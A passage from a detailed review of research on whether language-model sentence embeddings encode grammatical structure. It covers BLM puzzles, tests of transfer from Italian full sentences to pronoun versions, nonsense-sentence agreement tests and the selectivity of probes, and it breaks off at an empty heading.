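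The sentence level can also run alone, as a test of whether embeddings contain phrase structure. It then works as follows:

1. It arranges the 768 numbers of a sentence embedding in a grid of 32 by 24.
2. A convolutional layer slides a 15-by-15 window across the grid, and a linear layer reduces the result to five values, each with a spread around it.
3. The system draws a random number near each of the five values.
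4. A decoder expands the five random numbers into a vector as long as the original embedding.
5. The system compares this vector with the embeddings of eight sentences and chooses the best match.

The right choice is the only one of the eight sentences with the same phrase pattern as the input, though it is a different sentence. If the input is *The computer with the programs is broken*, the right choice could be *The owner of the parrots is coming*, which also has a singular subject and a plural attractor. To succeed, the system has to preserve the pattern in the five numbers, and most other information about the sentence is useless.

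During training, the system minimises this loss:

L_sent = max(0, 1 − score(ê, e⁺) + (1/7) Σₖ score(ê, eₖ)) + KL(z ‖ N(0, 1))

Here ê is the decoded vector, e⁺ is the embedding of the sentence with the same pattern, and the eₖ are the embeddings of the other seven sentences. The first term is zero when the right sentence scores at least 1 above the average of the wrong ones.

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the five numbers imprecise. For a value with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 and grows as σ shrinks. Reducing σ to 0.1 adds about 1.8, whereas the first term is only 1 when the right sentence scores no better than the average wrong one. The five numbers can therefore record a few coarse distinctions, such as singular versus plural, with little penalty, but recording exactly which of many nouns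 occurred would add a large one.

Merlo and colleagues took 4,004 sentences from each dataset, spread evenly over 14 patterns for agreement and seven for the verb alternations. They used 2,576 for training and 798 for testing. With averaged Electra embeddings, the F1 scores were:

| | English | French | Italian | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| Change of state | 0.909 | – | 0.960 | – |
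| Object drop | 0.951 | – | 0.975 | – |
| Spray/load (two versions) | 0.951, 0.952 | – | – | – |

Merlo and colleagues changed the five numbers one at a time to find out what each encodes. In French agreement, changing the first number made the system confuse patterns that differ in whether the second attractor is singular or plural. Changing the second or third made it confuse singular subjects and verbs with plural ones. In the English change-of-state sentences, one number separated agent subjects from theme subjects, and another separated phrases that name the agent, like *by the witch*, from other final phrases, such as *by chance*.

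The system might still do worse on phrases it has never seen. In their multilingual study, Nastase and colleagues built agreement sentences by combining the phrases from the seeds in every grammatical way, then split the sentences at random into training and test sets. If the 2026 sentences were built and split the same way, each test sentence is new, but most of its phrases will have appeared in training. The system could then have memorised that *the computers* is plural.

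### Solving the puzzle from 35 numbers

In the full system, the sentence level compresses each of the seven context sentences to five numbers. The task level thus receives 35 numbers, where the feed-forward network received 5,376. It compresses them once more and decodes a vector for the missing sentence, which the system compares with the candidate answers. Both levels learn together by minimising

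L = L_sent(s₁) + … + L_sent(s₇) + L_task

where s₁ to s₇ are the context sentences. L_task has the same form as L_sent, but contrasts the right answer with the wrong ones.

When the sentence level runs alone, its target is another sentence with the same phrase pattern. The puzzles have no phrase-pattern labels, so here the target is the input sentence itself, and the wrong outputs are other sentences from the same context.

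In type I, the sentence-level loss still encourages the system to encode structure. *The computer with the program is broken* and *The computers with the program are broken* differ only in being singular or plural, so the five numbers must encode that difference to tell them apart. In type III, they could encode the topic instead, because telling a sentence about a vase from one about letters requires no grammar. The sentence-level loss therefore encourages the system to encode structure least in type III, where the words vary most. There, the encouragement has to come mainly from the task level, through only 35 numbers.

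Averaging the scores of the wrong answers also makes the loss more lenient than the feed-forward network's loss, which compares the right answer with each wrong one separately. Suppose the right answer scores 2, one wrong answer scores 3 and the other six score 0. The wrong answers average 0.43, so the first term of the loss is zero even though the system chooses the wrong answer that scored 3. A candidate with a single incorrect attractor might well cause this mistake.

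Merlo and colleagues nevertheless found that the two-level system improved on the feed-forward network. For agreement and object drop, scores rose when the system was trained or tested on type III data. The improvement was weaker for spray/load. The system made noticeably fewer errors on change-of-state puzzles, where scores were already good. For agreement, it chose answers with the wrong verb form far less often, and most of its remaining mistakes concerned the sequence.

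Merlo and colleagues conclude that compression helps the system recognise patterns despite the varied words. But an improvement over the feed-forward network does not mean that type III has become a better training set than type I. The multilingual study from 2024 provides some numbers on this question, because it used a two-level system of the same design with 2,000 training puzzles per language and type. One difference is that it used the vector of a special token instead of the average of the token vectors. Nastase and Merlo report that these two kinds of embedding perform very similarly on a broad set of language tasks, but the 2024 scores are still only a rough guide to the 2026 results:

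| Language | Trained on | Tested on type I | Tested on type II | Tested on type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Type I | 0.884 | 0.757 | 0.638 |
| English | Type II | 0.772 | 0.670 | 0.620 |
| English | Type III | 0.739 | 0.662 | 0.654 |
| French | Type I | 0.948 | 0.868 | 0.820 |
| French | Type II | 0.972 | 0.903 | 0.870 |
| French | Type III | 0.923 | 0.883 | 0.860 |
| Italian | Type I | 0.845 | 0.875 | 0.806 |
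| Italian | Type II | 0.791 | 0.840 | 0.770 |
| Italian | Type III | 0.797 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| Romanian | Type I | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.314 |
| Romanian | Type II | 0.625 | 0.636 | 0.311 |
| Romanian | Type III | 0.280 | 0.379 | 0.353 |

On type III puzzles, training on type III gave better scores than training on type I in all four languages, but only by 0.02 to 0.04. In English, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. On the less varied puzzles, training on type III gave worse scores than training on type I in every case except French type II. The largest drop was in Romanian, from 0.733 to 0.280 on type I.

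In French, training on type II gave the best score on every test. Moderate variation may therefore work better than either extreme, although no other language shows this pattern.

Nastase and colleagues also pooled the training puzzles from all four languages. This lowered the English, French and Italian scores, compared with training on one language, by an average of 0.02 with type I puzzles and 0.15 with type III. Learning was much harder when both the words and the languages varied than when only one did. In Romanian, pooling lowered the scores by an average of 0.21 even with type I puzzles.

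### Was the structure already in the embeddings?

The two-level system may have done better on type III because the embeddings already contained the structure, but in a form the feed-forward network couldn't extract with 1,600 puzzles. Alternatively, the two-level system may have learned the structure from the additional training signal.

Electra's embeddings stay fixed throughout training, so any information the system has about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural must already be in the embedding. Training can only change how the system uses that information.

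Information about phrases may have been hard to extract because it occupies only part of the embedding. Nastase and Merlo (2024) found that such information, including a phrase's number or semantic role, is concentrated in specific regions of the embedding. A feed-forward network that receives seven whole embeddings has to learn to ignore most of its input, whereas a system that can pass on only five numbers per sentence has to discard nearly everything from the start.

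But an embedding that carries information about structure does not necessarily represent the structure itself. It could contain separate traces of *les*, *sont* and a plural ending, which the probe learns to combine. Nastase and colleagues favour this interpretation, in which the probe learns the abstraction during its training from clues in the pretrained model's embeddings.

The 2026 comparison cannot show which part of the new system produced the gains, because the two-level system differs from the feed-forward network in its window, compression, random noise and loss. Compression alone probably accounts for some of the improvement, since the dual autoencoder of 2023 also beat the feed-forward network on French type III puzzles without comparing individual sentences. Removing the seven sentence-level terms from the loss while keeping the five-number limit would test whether the gains on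 type III depend on comparing sentences.

Research on pictures also suggests that the form of the input matters. Merlo and colleagues cite work by van Steenkiste and colleagues on visual puzzles similar to Raven's matrices, in which systems learned from fewer examples when their representations kept properties such as colour and position separate. Sentence embeddings that separated grammatical number from word choice might likewise help models learn varied BLM puzzles from fewer examples.

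### English encoders and Romance sentences

The explanation that varied words overwhelm the system in languages with less training text depends on what text the encoders, the language models that supply the embeddings, were trained on. Google's *electra-base-discriminator*, which both the 2024 and the 2026 studies used, is labeled only as English on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Keras' *ElectraBackbone model* lists English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, a collection of books, as the training text for the small version of Electra. The version in the BLM studies was probably trained on similar material.

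Nastase and colleagues nevertheless describe Electra as multilingual. If it is in fact an English model, its training text will have contained French, Italian and Romanian only in names, titles and stray quotations. Its poor results in Romanian would then be weak evidence of how varied vocabulary affects a model trained on Romanian.

English did not do best, contrary to the obvious prediction. In the 2024 grid, French scored higher than English for every pairing of training and test type, and Italian did so for all but one. Merlo and colleagues' sentence-level scores for change of state and object drop are also higher in Italian than in English. An encoder with little knowledge of a language can evidently still support good scores in it.

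This may be because French and Italian mark number on their articles, and an encoder can preserve the difference between *le* and *les* without knowing French. Romanian relies more on noun endings, and an encoder with an English vocabulary probably breaks those nouns into arbitrary pieces.

The kind of embedding matters most for Romanian. In 2024, the sentence level alone, using the special-token vector, scored at least 0.975 in the other three languages but only 0.673 in Romanian. With averaged embeddings in 2026, the Romanian score was 0.896. The special token is meant to summarise the sentence, but it may do this poorly in an unfamiliar language. An average includes every piece of every word, so it is more likely to retain word endings.

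### How much data does variety need?

The French experiments of 2023 suggest that the benefit of variety depends on the amount of training data. The clearest comparison is between training on type II and on type III, because those training sets are equal in size. With nearly 35,000 puzzles, training on type III instead of type II raised the feed-forward network's score on type III puzzles by 0.13 and lowered its score on type II puzzles by 0.05. With about 2,000 puzzles, it made almost no difference to either score.

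For this network and this encoder, the added variety must start to help somewhere in between. About 2,000 puzzles may be nearly enough for the two-level system, since training on type III already gave slightly better scores on type III puzzles than training on type I did.

Experiments with SCAN, an artificial language of commands, also show that variety can help. In one well-known version, the training data includes *jump* on its own and commands such as *walk twice*, but no longer commands containing *jump*. Standard networks then usually fail on *jump twice*. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel et al., 2022) reports that standard networks came close to perfect scores when many more verbs were added to the training data. A network can learn separately how each of a few verbs combines with *twice*, but when there are many verbs, it is easier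 to learn what *twice* does to any verb.

The added verbs in SCAN increase the vocabulary of the whole dataset, whereas type III varies the words within each puzzle. A BLM training set could likewise use many more seeds but keep the words constant within each puzzle. The network would have to find a pattern that works for hundreds of nouns, but each puzzle would remain as easy to follow as a type I puzzle. If this improved scores on type III with only 2,000 training puzzles, it would show that a larger vocabulary can help even where mixing words within a puzzle does not.

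## Does structure learned from full sentences carry over to pronoun versions?

Structure learned from full sentences alone mostly does not carry over to pronoun versions. In tests on Italian, a system trained on full sentences recognised their patterns but did little better than guessing once pronouns and adverbs replaced the nouns. A system trained on the pronoun sentences had much the same trouble with the full ones. A system trained on both versions did well on both, at least with embeddings from an Italian language model.

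Even with maximal lexical variation, a BLM puzzle only replaces nouns with other nouns. In *Multilingual vs. Monolingual Transformer Models in Encoding Linguistic Structure and Lexical Abstraction*, Nastase, Samo and colleagues (2025) replaced the nouns with pronouns, turning sentences like *The authors wrote the paper* into sentences like *They wrote it*. The two versions have the same structure and semantic roles, but the verb is the only content word they share. They call this lexical abstraction. If an embedding represents structure independently of words, a system that has learned to find the structure in one version should also find it in the other.

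### From farmers and eggs to "they" and "those"

The sentences come from a dataset that Samo (2025) presented in *A structured synthetic dataset of English and Italian verb alternations*. It covers change-of-state verbs like *break* and object-drop verbs like *paint*. Nastase and colleagues used the Italian part, in which every puzzle has a full and a pronoun version. These sentences are from a puzzle about frying:

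| | Pronoun version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Loro friggevano quelle lì per noi* (they were frying those for us) | *Le contadine friggevano delle uova per la serata* (the farmers were frying eggs for the evening) |
| 3 | *Quelle lì erano fritte da loro per noi* (those were fried by them for us) | *Le uova erano fritte dalle contadine per la serata* (the eggs were fried by the farmers for the evening) |
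| 7 | *Quelle lì friggevano per noi* (those were frying for us) | *Le uova friggevano per la serata* (the eggs were frying for the evening) |
| Answer | *Quelle lì friggevano da poco* (those had been frying for a short while) | *Le uova friggevano da pochi minuti* (the eggs had been frying for a few minutes) |

The researchers chose the pronouns and adverbs by hand to keep the sentences acceptable. Samo and Merlo had worked in the opposite direction, using frames with pronouns to find nouns for full sentences of this kind. They gave a language model frames such as *she broke the …* and *… broke it*, picked nouns from its 25 most probable suggestions, and translated the results into Italian.

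The two versions do not always match exactly. Italian merges *da* (by) with a following article, so *da loro* in the pronoun version corresponds to *dalle contadine* in the full version. In a puzzle about an artist reciting a poem, the active verb is present tense in the full version (*recita*) but past tense in the pronoun version (*recitava*), and "in old Florentine" becomes "for them" in the pronoun version. Differences like these could lower the scores slightly even if a system relied on structure.

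### Finding a sentence with the same pattern

The first experiment used the sentence level of the two-level system. This level compresses an embedding to five numbers, then picks which of eight sentences has the same pattern as the input, so guessing would score 0.125. Nastase and colleagues sampled 6,000 sentences, spread evenly over eight patterns, and used 3,840 for training, 960 for validation and 1,200 for testing. The verbs in the test sentences did not appear in training.

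They took averaged embeddings from two models: Google's Electra, which the other BLM studies also used, and a version of Electra trained on Italian. The F1 scores, averaged over three runs, were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Google's Electra | Italian Electra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | Pronoun | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Full | Full | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Pronoun | Full | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Full | Pronoun | 0.20 | 0.32 |
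| Both | Pronoun | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Both | Full | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Three of the four crossed scores in the third and fourth rows are below 0.25, the score expected from a system that could tell only active from passive and guessed among the four remaining options. This assumes that the eight options are the six patterns both verb classes share plus a different seventh sentence from each class, which would make four active and four passive. Both versions mark the passive in the same way, with a form of *essere* (to be) and a participle, as in *erano fritte*. The system evidently could not use even this distinction reliably when the nouns became pronouns or the reverse.

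The 0.78 for full sentences is also low compared with a later test of the same kind. Merlo and colleagues used the same Google model and fewer training sentences, and Italian scored above 0.95 for both verb classes. Nastase and colleagues pooled the two classes and tested on unfamiliar verbs, and either change could have made the task harder. But Italian Electra still reached 0.92, so unfamiliar verbs add little difficulty when the embeddings come from a model trained on Italian.

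#### Four cues that identify every pronoun pattern

Nastase and colleagues suspect that the high scores on pronoun sentences may partly reflect overfitting, because the vocabulary is so repetitive. Their printed examples show how easy the task could be. In both puzzles, the agent is a personal pronoun such as *lei* (she), and the thing acted on is a demonstrative such as *questa* (this). Together with the auxiliary and the last phrase, these words identify all eight patterns:

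| Sentence, in English | Personal pronoun as agent | Demonstrative | Auxiliary | Last phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She recited this for them | yes | yes | no | *per* |
| She recited this from here | yes | yes | no | *da* |
| This was recited by her for them | yes | yes | yes | *per* |
| This was recited by her from here | yes | yes | yes | *da* |
| This was recited for them | no | yes | yes | *per* |
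| This was recited from here | no | yes | yes | *da* |
| She recited for them | yes | no | no | *per* |
| Those were frying for us | no | yes | no | *per* |

No two rows are the same, so a system could identify every pattern just from the words it contains, without using their order or knowing who did what. This is clearest in the last two rows. In the full versions, telling *L'artista recita* (the artist recites) from *Le uova friggevano* (the eggs were frying) requires some knowledge of artists and eggs, or of the verbs. In the pronoun versions, a system only has to tell *lei* from *quelle*, and if it relied on that difference, it would not be able to use it in a full sentence.

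The cue is not perfectly reliable, because *loro* is the agent in the frying puzzle but also appears in *per loro* (for them) in the recitation puzzle. A larger set of pronouns, with demonstratives for some agents and personal pronouns for some of the things acted on, would make the shortcut much less useful.

#### The decoder may also fail

A crossed score can be low even when the five numbers capture the structure. The system also has to expand those numbers into a vector that matches the right option, and if it trained only on pronoun sentences, it learned to produce vectors that resemble the embeddings of pronoun sentences. It might compress *Le uova erano fritte* correctly and still choose the wrong option, because all the options are full sentences.

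One check would be to train a simple classifier to identify the pattern from the five numbers for one version, then apply it to the other. Another would be to subtract each version's average embedding from its sentence embeddings before training, which would remove any constant difference between pronoun sentences and full ones. If the crossed scores then rose sharply, the original failure would have had little to do with structure.

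### Transfer in whole puzzles

The second experiment used the full two-level system on complete puzzles with maximal lexical variation. Each version had 2,000 puzzles for training and 300 for testing. The researchers mixed change-of-state and object-drop puzzles so the system could not succeed by always giving the same kind of answer.

They also held out three of the thirty verbs in each class, so the system could not memorise the test verbs' classes during training. The held-out change-of-state verbs were *illuminare* (to light up), *scheggiare* (to chip) and *strappare* (to tear), and the held-out object-drop verbs were *intagliare* (to carve), *scrivere* (to write) and *stirare* (to iron).

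As with single sentences, it did well when trained and tested on the same version of the puzzles and poorly otherwise. After training on pronoun puzzles, it scored 0.24 on full puzzles with Google's Electra and 0.56 with Italian Electra. Each puzzle has ten candidates, so guessing would score 0.10. The Italian Electra score is by far the best evidence of transfer in the study.

Random guessing may be too low a baseline, though. Four of the ten candidates have an active verb, no object and a final phrase that names neither the agent nor the thing acted on. They differ only in whether the subject is the agent and whether the sentence contains *si*. A system that carried over only this general form would choose among the four and score 0.25, almost exactly the score obtained with Google's Electra. The system using Italian Electra must have carried over more than that. The two printed puzzles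 omit the two candidates that test *si*, leaving eight, and in such a puzzle a system that carried over only the general form would score 0.50. Counting the wrong answers by type would help to show how much of the 0.56 depends on semantic roles.

Nastase and colleagues also write that the system generalises much better with Italian Electra when trained only on full puzzles, scoring 0.95 against 0.67. They do not say in that sentence whether the test puzzles were full or pronoun versions, so it is safer not to count these scores as evidence of transfer. If the test puzzles were pronoun versions, 0.95 would be nearly perfect transfer, and even 0.67 would be hard to reconcile with their statement that testing across versions gives low results. If they were full versions, the scores would show only that the system can handle new verbs.

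The evidence is also limited because the 300 test puzzles use very few verbs, so one unusual verb could shift the average noticeably. Repeating the training three times does not reduce this risk, because the verbs stay the same. Ten rounds, each holding out a different three verbs per class, would test every verb once.

Holding out so few verbs may also have made the test puzzles less varied than the label "maximal" suggests. If the seven context sentences in a change-of-state puzzle use only three verbs, one of those verbs must appear at least three times. The training puzzles have 27 verbs to draw on, so they can use a different one in every sentence.

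### Is structure stored differently, or did the system learn different cues?

One explanation for the poor transfer is that a language model encodes the structure of *They fried those* differently from that of *The farmers fried eggs*. The other is that the embeddings have enough in common for transfer, but a system trained on one version learns the cues that work best there, such as *lei* and *questa*, because its training doesn't favor cues that work in both.

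Mixed training seems to favour the second explanation. Since the embeddings stay fixed, they must already have contained the information the system used to score 0.91 and 0.81 with Italian Electra. But each training item contained either full sentences or pronoun sentences, so the system never had to match *They fried those* with *The farmers fried eggs*. In principle, it could have learned a separate set of cues for each type.

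To see whether it did, Nastase and colleagues plotted the five-number representations on a two-dimensional map designed to keep similar ones close together. Sentences with the same structure and roles formed clusters, and with Italian Electra the full and pronoun sentences were more closely mixed within each cluster. This suggests that the system found a shared code for both versions, which also saves space when it has only five numbers to work with. However, the map shows sentences from the training items, so it is weaker evidence about new sentences. A more direct test would give the system a full sentence as input and eight pronoun sentences to choose from.

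Mixed training also lowered scores compared with training on the test version alone. With Google's Electra, they fell by 0.16 on pronoun sentences and 0.21 on full ones, and with Italian Electra by 0.07 and 0.11. If both versions encoded structure in exactly the same way, adding the other version should not lower the scores. But if the mixed training set was no larger than the others, it had only about half as many sentences of each version, which could account for some of the loss. Training on half of the full sentences, with no pronoun sentences added, would show how much.

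A comparison of natural and synthetic sentences also supports the idea that models learn the cues of their training set. In *Comparing Natural and Synthetic Structured Data*, Samo and Merlo (2026) studied the passive in French and Italian. Models trained on synthetic sentences reached the maximum score on other synthetic sentences but did not reliably generalise to natural ones, whereas models trained on natural sentences did well on both. Apparently, the models trained on the more varied natural sentences learned cues that also worked in the simpler synthetic ones. The sentence experiment with Italian Electra may show the same asymmetry, since transfer from full to pronoun sentences (0.32) was better than the reverse (0.23).

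There is also some evidence that models encode function words and lexical words differently. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that function words settle into their final relationships earlier in training than nouns, verbs and other lexical words. This finding concerns the vectors of individual words, and settling earlier does not imply that whole sentences end up with separate structures.

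*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) is more relevant to the question. In a sentence like *What did the artist paint?*, *what* is the filler, and the gap is the place after *paint* where an object would normally go. The researchers could transfer this filler-gap property between a model's representations of different constructions, so the constructions share some structure. But the transfer was stronger when the sentences matched in animacy, meaning that both involved a person or both involved a thing. This was true even within a single construction. Shared structure can therefore still depend partly on the kind of word that fills it.

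Similarly, the two versions of the Italian sentences may well overlap only partly. The 0.56 on full puzzles is hard to explain without some overlap, but mixed training would probably lower performance less if the overlap were complete.

Nastase and colleagues conclude from the difference between the two encoders that training on many languages does not lead to more abstract representations. But Google's Electra is probably an English model, so its lower scores may reflect how little Italian was in its training data. A fairer test would compare Italian Electra with a model known to have been trained on many languages, including plenty of Italian.

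### Asking Llama to rewrite the sentences

Nastase and colleagues also prompted Llama 3.1 8B, a small generative model from 2024, to write the pronoun versions itself. The input was either Italian sentences or their English translations, but the output always had to be in Italian. The prompt contained one or five worked examples, and there were 100 test sentences.

| Input | Examples | Exact matches | Structure score | Pronouns and adverbs, relative to the reference |
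|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| English | 5 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Italian | 1 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Italian | 5 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The structure score is an F1 that compares the grammatical relations an automatic parser finds in Llama's sentence with those it finds in the reference. Exact match is a strict measure because a noun phrase often has several acceptable replacements. The last column is lenient because it counts pronouns and adverbs without checking whether they are the right ones. Nastase and colleagues call all three measures rough and say the measures overestimate performance.

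The researchers wanted to know whether the model handles the structure of English sentences better, since earlier research suggested that Llama models work internally in something close to English. The scores show no such advantage, but the model had to translate the English input, whereas it could copy the verb and word order from the Italian input. Asking for English pronoun sentences from English input would separate the difficulty of handling structure from that of translating. That test would also need a newer model, because results from an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 are weak evidence of what current models can do.

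## What do nonsense words and held-out vocabularies show?

Language models usually keep much, but not all, of their grammatical ability when sentences stop making sense. The clearest exception is BERT, which fell close to chance on meaningless sentences that contained an attractor. Other experiments use sensible sentences but limit what a probe can memorise, for example by testing it on words absent from its training data. Both approaches address cues that remain in a type III puzzle, where the sentences are ordinary and the probe may have seen every word before.

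### Meaningless sentences in four languages

In *Dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, a model can give *bark* a higher probability than *barks* just because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed such cues from meaning in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They took sentences in which at least three words separate two words that must agree, and replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*, in which the second verb must still be singular.

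They used no probe. They trained LSTMs on Wikipedia to predict the next word, then checked whether the networks gave the right form a higher probability than the form with the wrong number. For comparison, they also tested a simple model that counts word sequences and predicts each word from the four before it. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Language | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Counting model, original | Counting model, nonsense |
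|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

The LSTMs scored between 7 and 14 points lower on nonsense sentences than on real ones. The counting model's score dropped more than the LSTM's in Italian, English and Russian, but not in Hebrew, so the LSTM's lead was larger on nonsense in those three languages.

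Transformers have since replaced LSTMs, but the study is still useful because it also tested people. Italian speakers chose the right form in 94.5 per cent of the original sentences and 88.4 per cent of the nonsense ones. Their score fell by 6.1 points and the LSTM's by 6.6, so a fall of this size is not evidence that a system lacks the rule.

Part of the fall may come from ambiguity. In the nonsense phrase *orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale/i*, the adjective "pedestrian" can describe either the orchard (*orto*, singular) or the rules (*regolamenti*, plural). The expected answer was the singular, but both the people and the network preferred the plural. In phrases of this type, people's accuracy fell from 91.5 to 79.4 per cent and the network's from 98.5 to 76.9. Readers normally use meaning to work out which noun an adjective belongs to, so a nonsense phrase can leave the structure unclear.

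The English average combines two opposite changes. Accuracy fell from 89.6 to 68.7 per cent when a clause came between subject and verb, but rose from 67.5 to 82.5 per cent when the sentence joined two verbs. It rose because some of the original sentences were ambiguous. In *if you have any questions or need/needs*, for example, *needs* could be a noun. There were only 41 original English sentences, so these figures are less reliable than those for Hebrew and Russian, which had about 400 each.

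### BERT and attractors

In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) tested the transformer BERT more strictly. They filled nine sentence templates with random nouns and verbs, as in *The gift in the origins reflects*. They then hid the verb and checked whether BERT gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one. Half the subjects were singular and half plural, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

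In templates without an attractor, BERT did nearly as well on nonsense as on sensible sentences. The one exception was sentences like *The prisons insist the surprise happens*, and BERT succeeded on those too once the researchers added *that* after the first verb. In templates with an attractor, it did well on sensible sentences but fell close to 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, on nonsense.

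If BERT had always matched the verb to the nearest noun, it would have scored zero rather than 50 per cent, because the attractor in these nonsense sentences always differed in number from the subject. BERT may have followed the subject in some sentences and the attractor in others, or it may have favoured one verb form throughout. Separate scores for singular and plural subjects would help distinguish these possibilities.

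The data may also contain errors. Two of the nine printed examples seem to break the agreement rule. One marks *flows* as the right verb for *the bombings*, and the other contains *the cage examine*. If these errors are in the dataset and are not just misprints, they would have pushed some scores towards 50 per cent.

Lasri and colleagues also replaced one word at a time in natural sentences from Wikipedia. In *The mouse that the cats chase runs*, the form of *runs* depends only on *mouse*. But in sentences like this, replacing the subject had little effect on BERT's performance, while replacing words close to the final verb could reduce it considerably. The researchers concluded that BERT relies partly on particular word sequences, some of which it may have memorised.

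Newer results confirm that BERT can handle attractors when the words make sense. *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports that the smaller version of BERT preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 of 1,000 pairs, such as *The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes* and the same sentence with *avoids*. This test was easier, though, because some attractors matched the subject in number. Studdiford and Misra's results with invented nouns show that some dependence on familiar words has persisted.

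### Probes and invented words

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In *The chef melted the butter*, each *the* is linked to its noun and both nouns are linked to *melted*, so *chef* and *butter* are two links apart. A structural probe tries to recover such trees from token vectors. It learns a matrix B for which

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j

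where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the two words. It then draws the tree that connects all the words with the shortest total distance.

A common score for such trees is the percentage of correct links, which can be high without any knowledge of grammar. In the sentence about the chef, linking every word to the next one gets three of the four links right, or 75 per cent. Even a tree picked at random from the 125 possible ones would get 40 per cent on average.

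In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The invented words kept regular endings, such as the plural *-s*, and the correct trees stayed the same. They probed the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

All scores fell. With a probe trained to predict the links, the three models lost an average of 15.4 percentage points. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only each word's fixed vector and position.

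The structural probe gave a less favourable result. Its score was the correlation between predicted and true distances, and the baseline was the most common tree for a sentence of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 achieved by linking neighbouring words.

BERT kept a large lead with one probe and a small one with the other on the same sentences, so Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about what the language models know. They wrote that the weakness may lie in the probes, which were trained only on ordinary sentences. Training them on invented words would have been fairer, but there weren't enough invented words.

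### Unfamiliar words or missing structure?

Invented words differ from ordinary words in how they are tokenized, as well as in lacking meaning. BERT has a fixed list of tokens and splits any word not on it, so *blicket* might become three fragments that rarely occur together. A probe trained on ordinary words then receives vectors unlike any in its training data. It may fail for that reason even if the model has represented the structure correctly.

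This objection applies to the invented words of Hall Maudslay and Cotterell but much less to Lasri and colleagues, who used only nouns and verbs from BERT's vocabulary. Rare words do not easily explain their result either. Their Wikipedia sentences drew on the same vocabulary as their nonsense sentences, and BERT often did better on the Wikipedia sentences than on the simple sentences about boys and cats. The nonsense sentences were unfamiliar mostly in how they combined words. Common words probably still occurred more often in the Wikipedia sentences, so the comparison is not perfect.

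In *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, Goodale and Mascarenhas created new words without splitting them. They trained a generator on the vectors that a language model uses for nouns, then fed the model similar new vectors from the generator. Completely random vectors did not work, which suggests that a model can process a new word normally only if it resembles familiar ones.

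Their question was whether a noun affects the vector of the adjective before it. It should matter for *skilled*, since a skilled surgeon and a skilled carpenter have different skills, but hardly at all for *French*. They trained one probe to predict the adjective's final vector from its initial vector alone, and another that also received the noun. The gain in cosine similarity from adding the noun was:

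| Model and nouns | Adjectives like *French* | Adjectives like *skilled* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence model, real nouns | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.048 |
| Sentence model, generated nouns | −0.035 | 0.016 | 0.051 |
| BERT-base, real nouns | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| BERT-base, generated nouns | −0.039 | −0.012 | 0.027 |

With generated nouns, adding the noun made BERT's predictions worse for both kinds of adjective. Goodale and Mascarenhas concluded that BERT, unlike the sentence model, did not treat new nouns systematically. But the difference between the two kinds of adjective was as large as before in both models. The unfamiliar vectors may have made the second probe less accurate overall without removing the pattern it was meant to detect.

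### How much can a probe memorise?

*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) described lexical memorisation, in which a system learns that *animal* is often the second word in a correct pair, instead of learning how the two words are related. A probe for grammatical number could likewise memorise which nouns are plural.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, *computer* might always count as an adverb in the control task. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and remembering their labels. Then

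selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. With 45 possible parts of speech, the results included:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

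The first two probes score about equally well on the real task, but the second can memorise almost any set of labels, so its 97.3 is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the real task by only 0.1 points and made memorising much harder. The five-number bottleneck in Merlo and colleagues' two-level system may have a similar effect.

Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks better. The linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on the second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on memorised labels.

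#### What does a control score measure?

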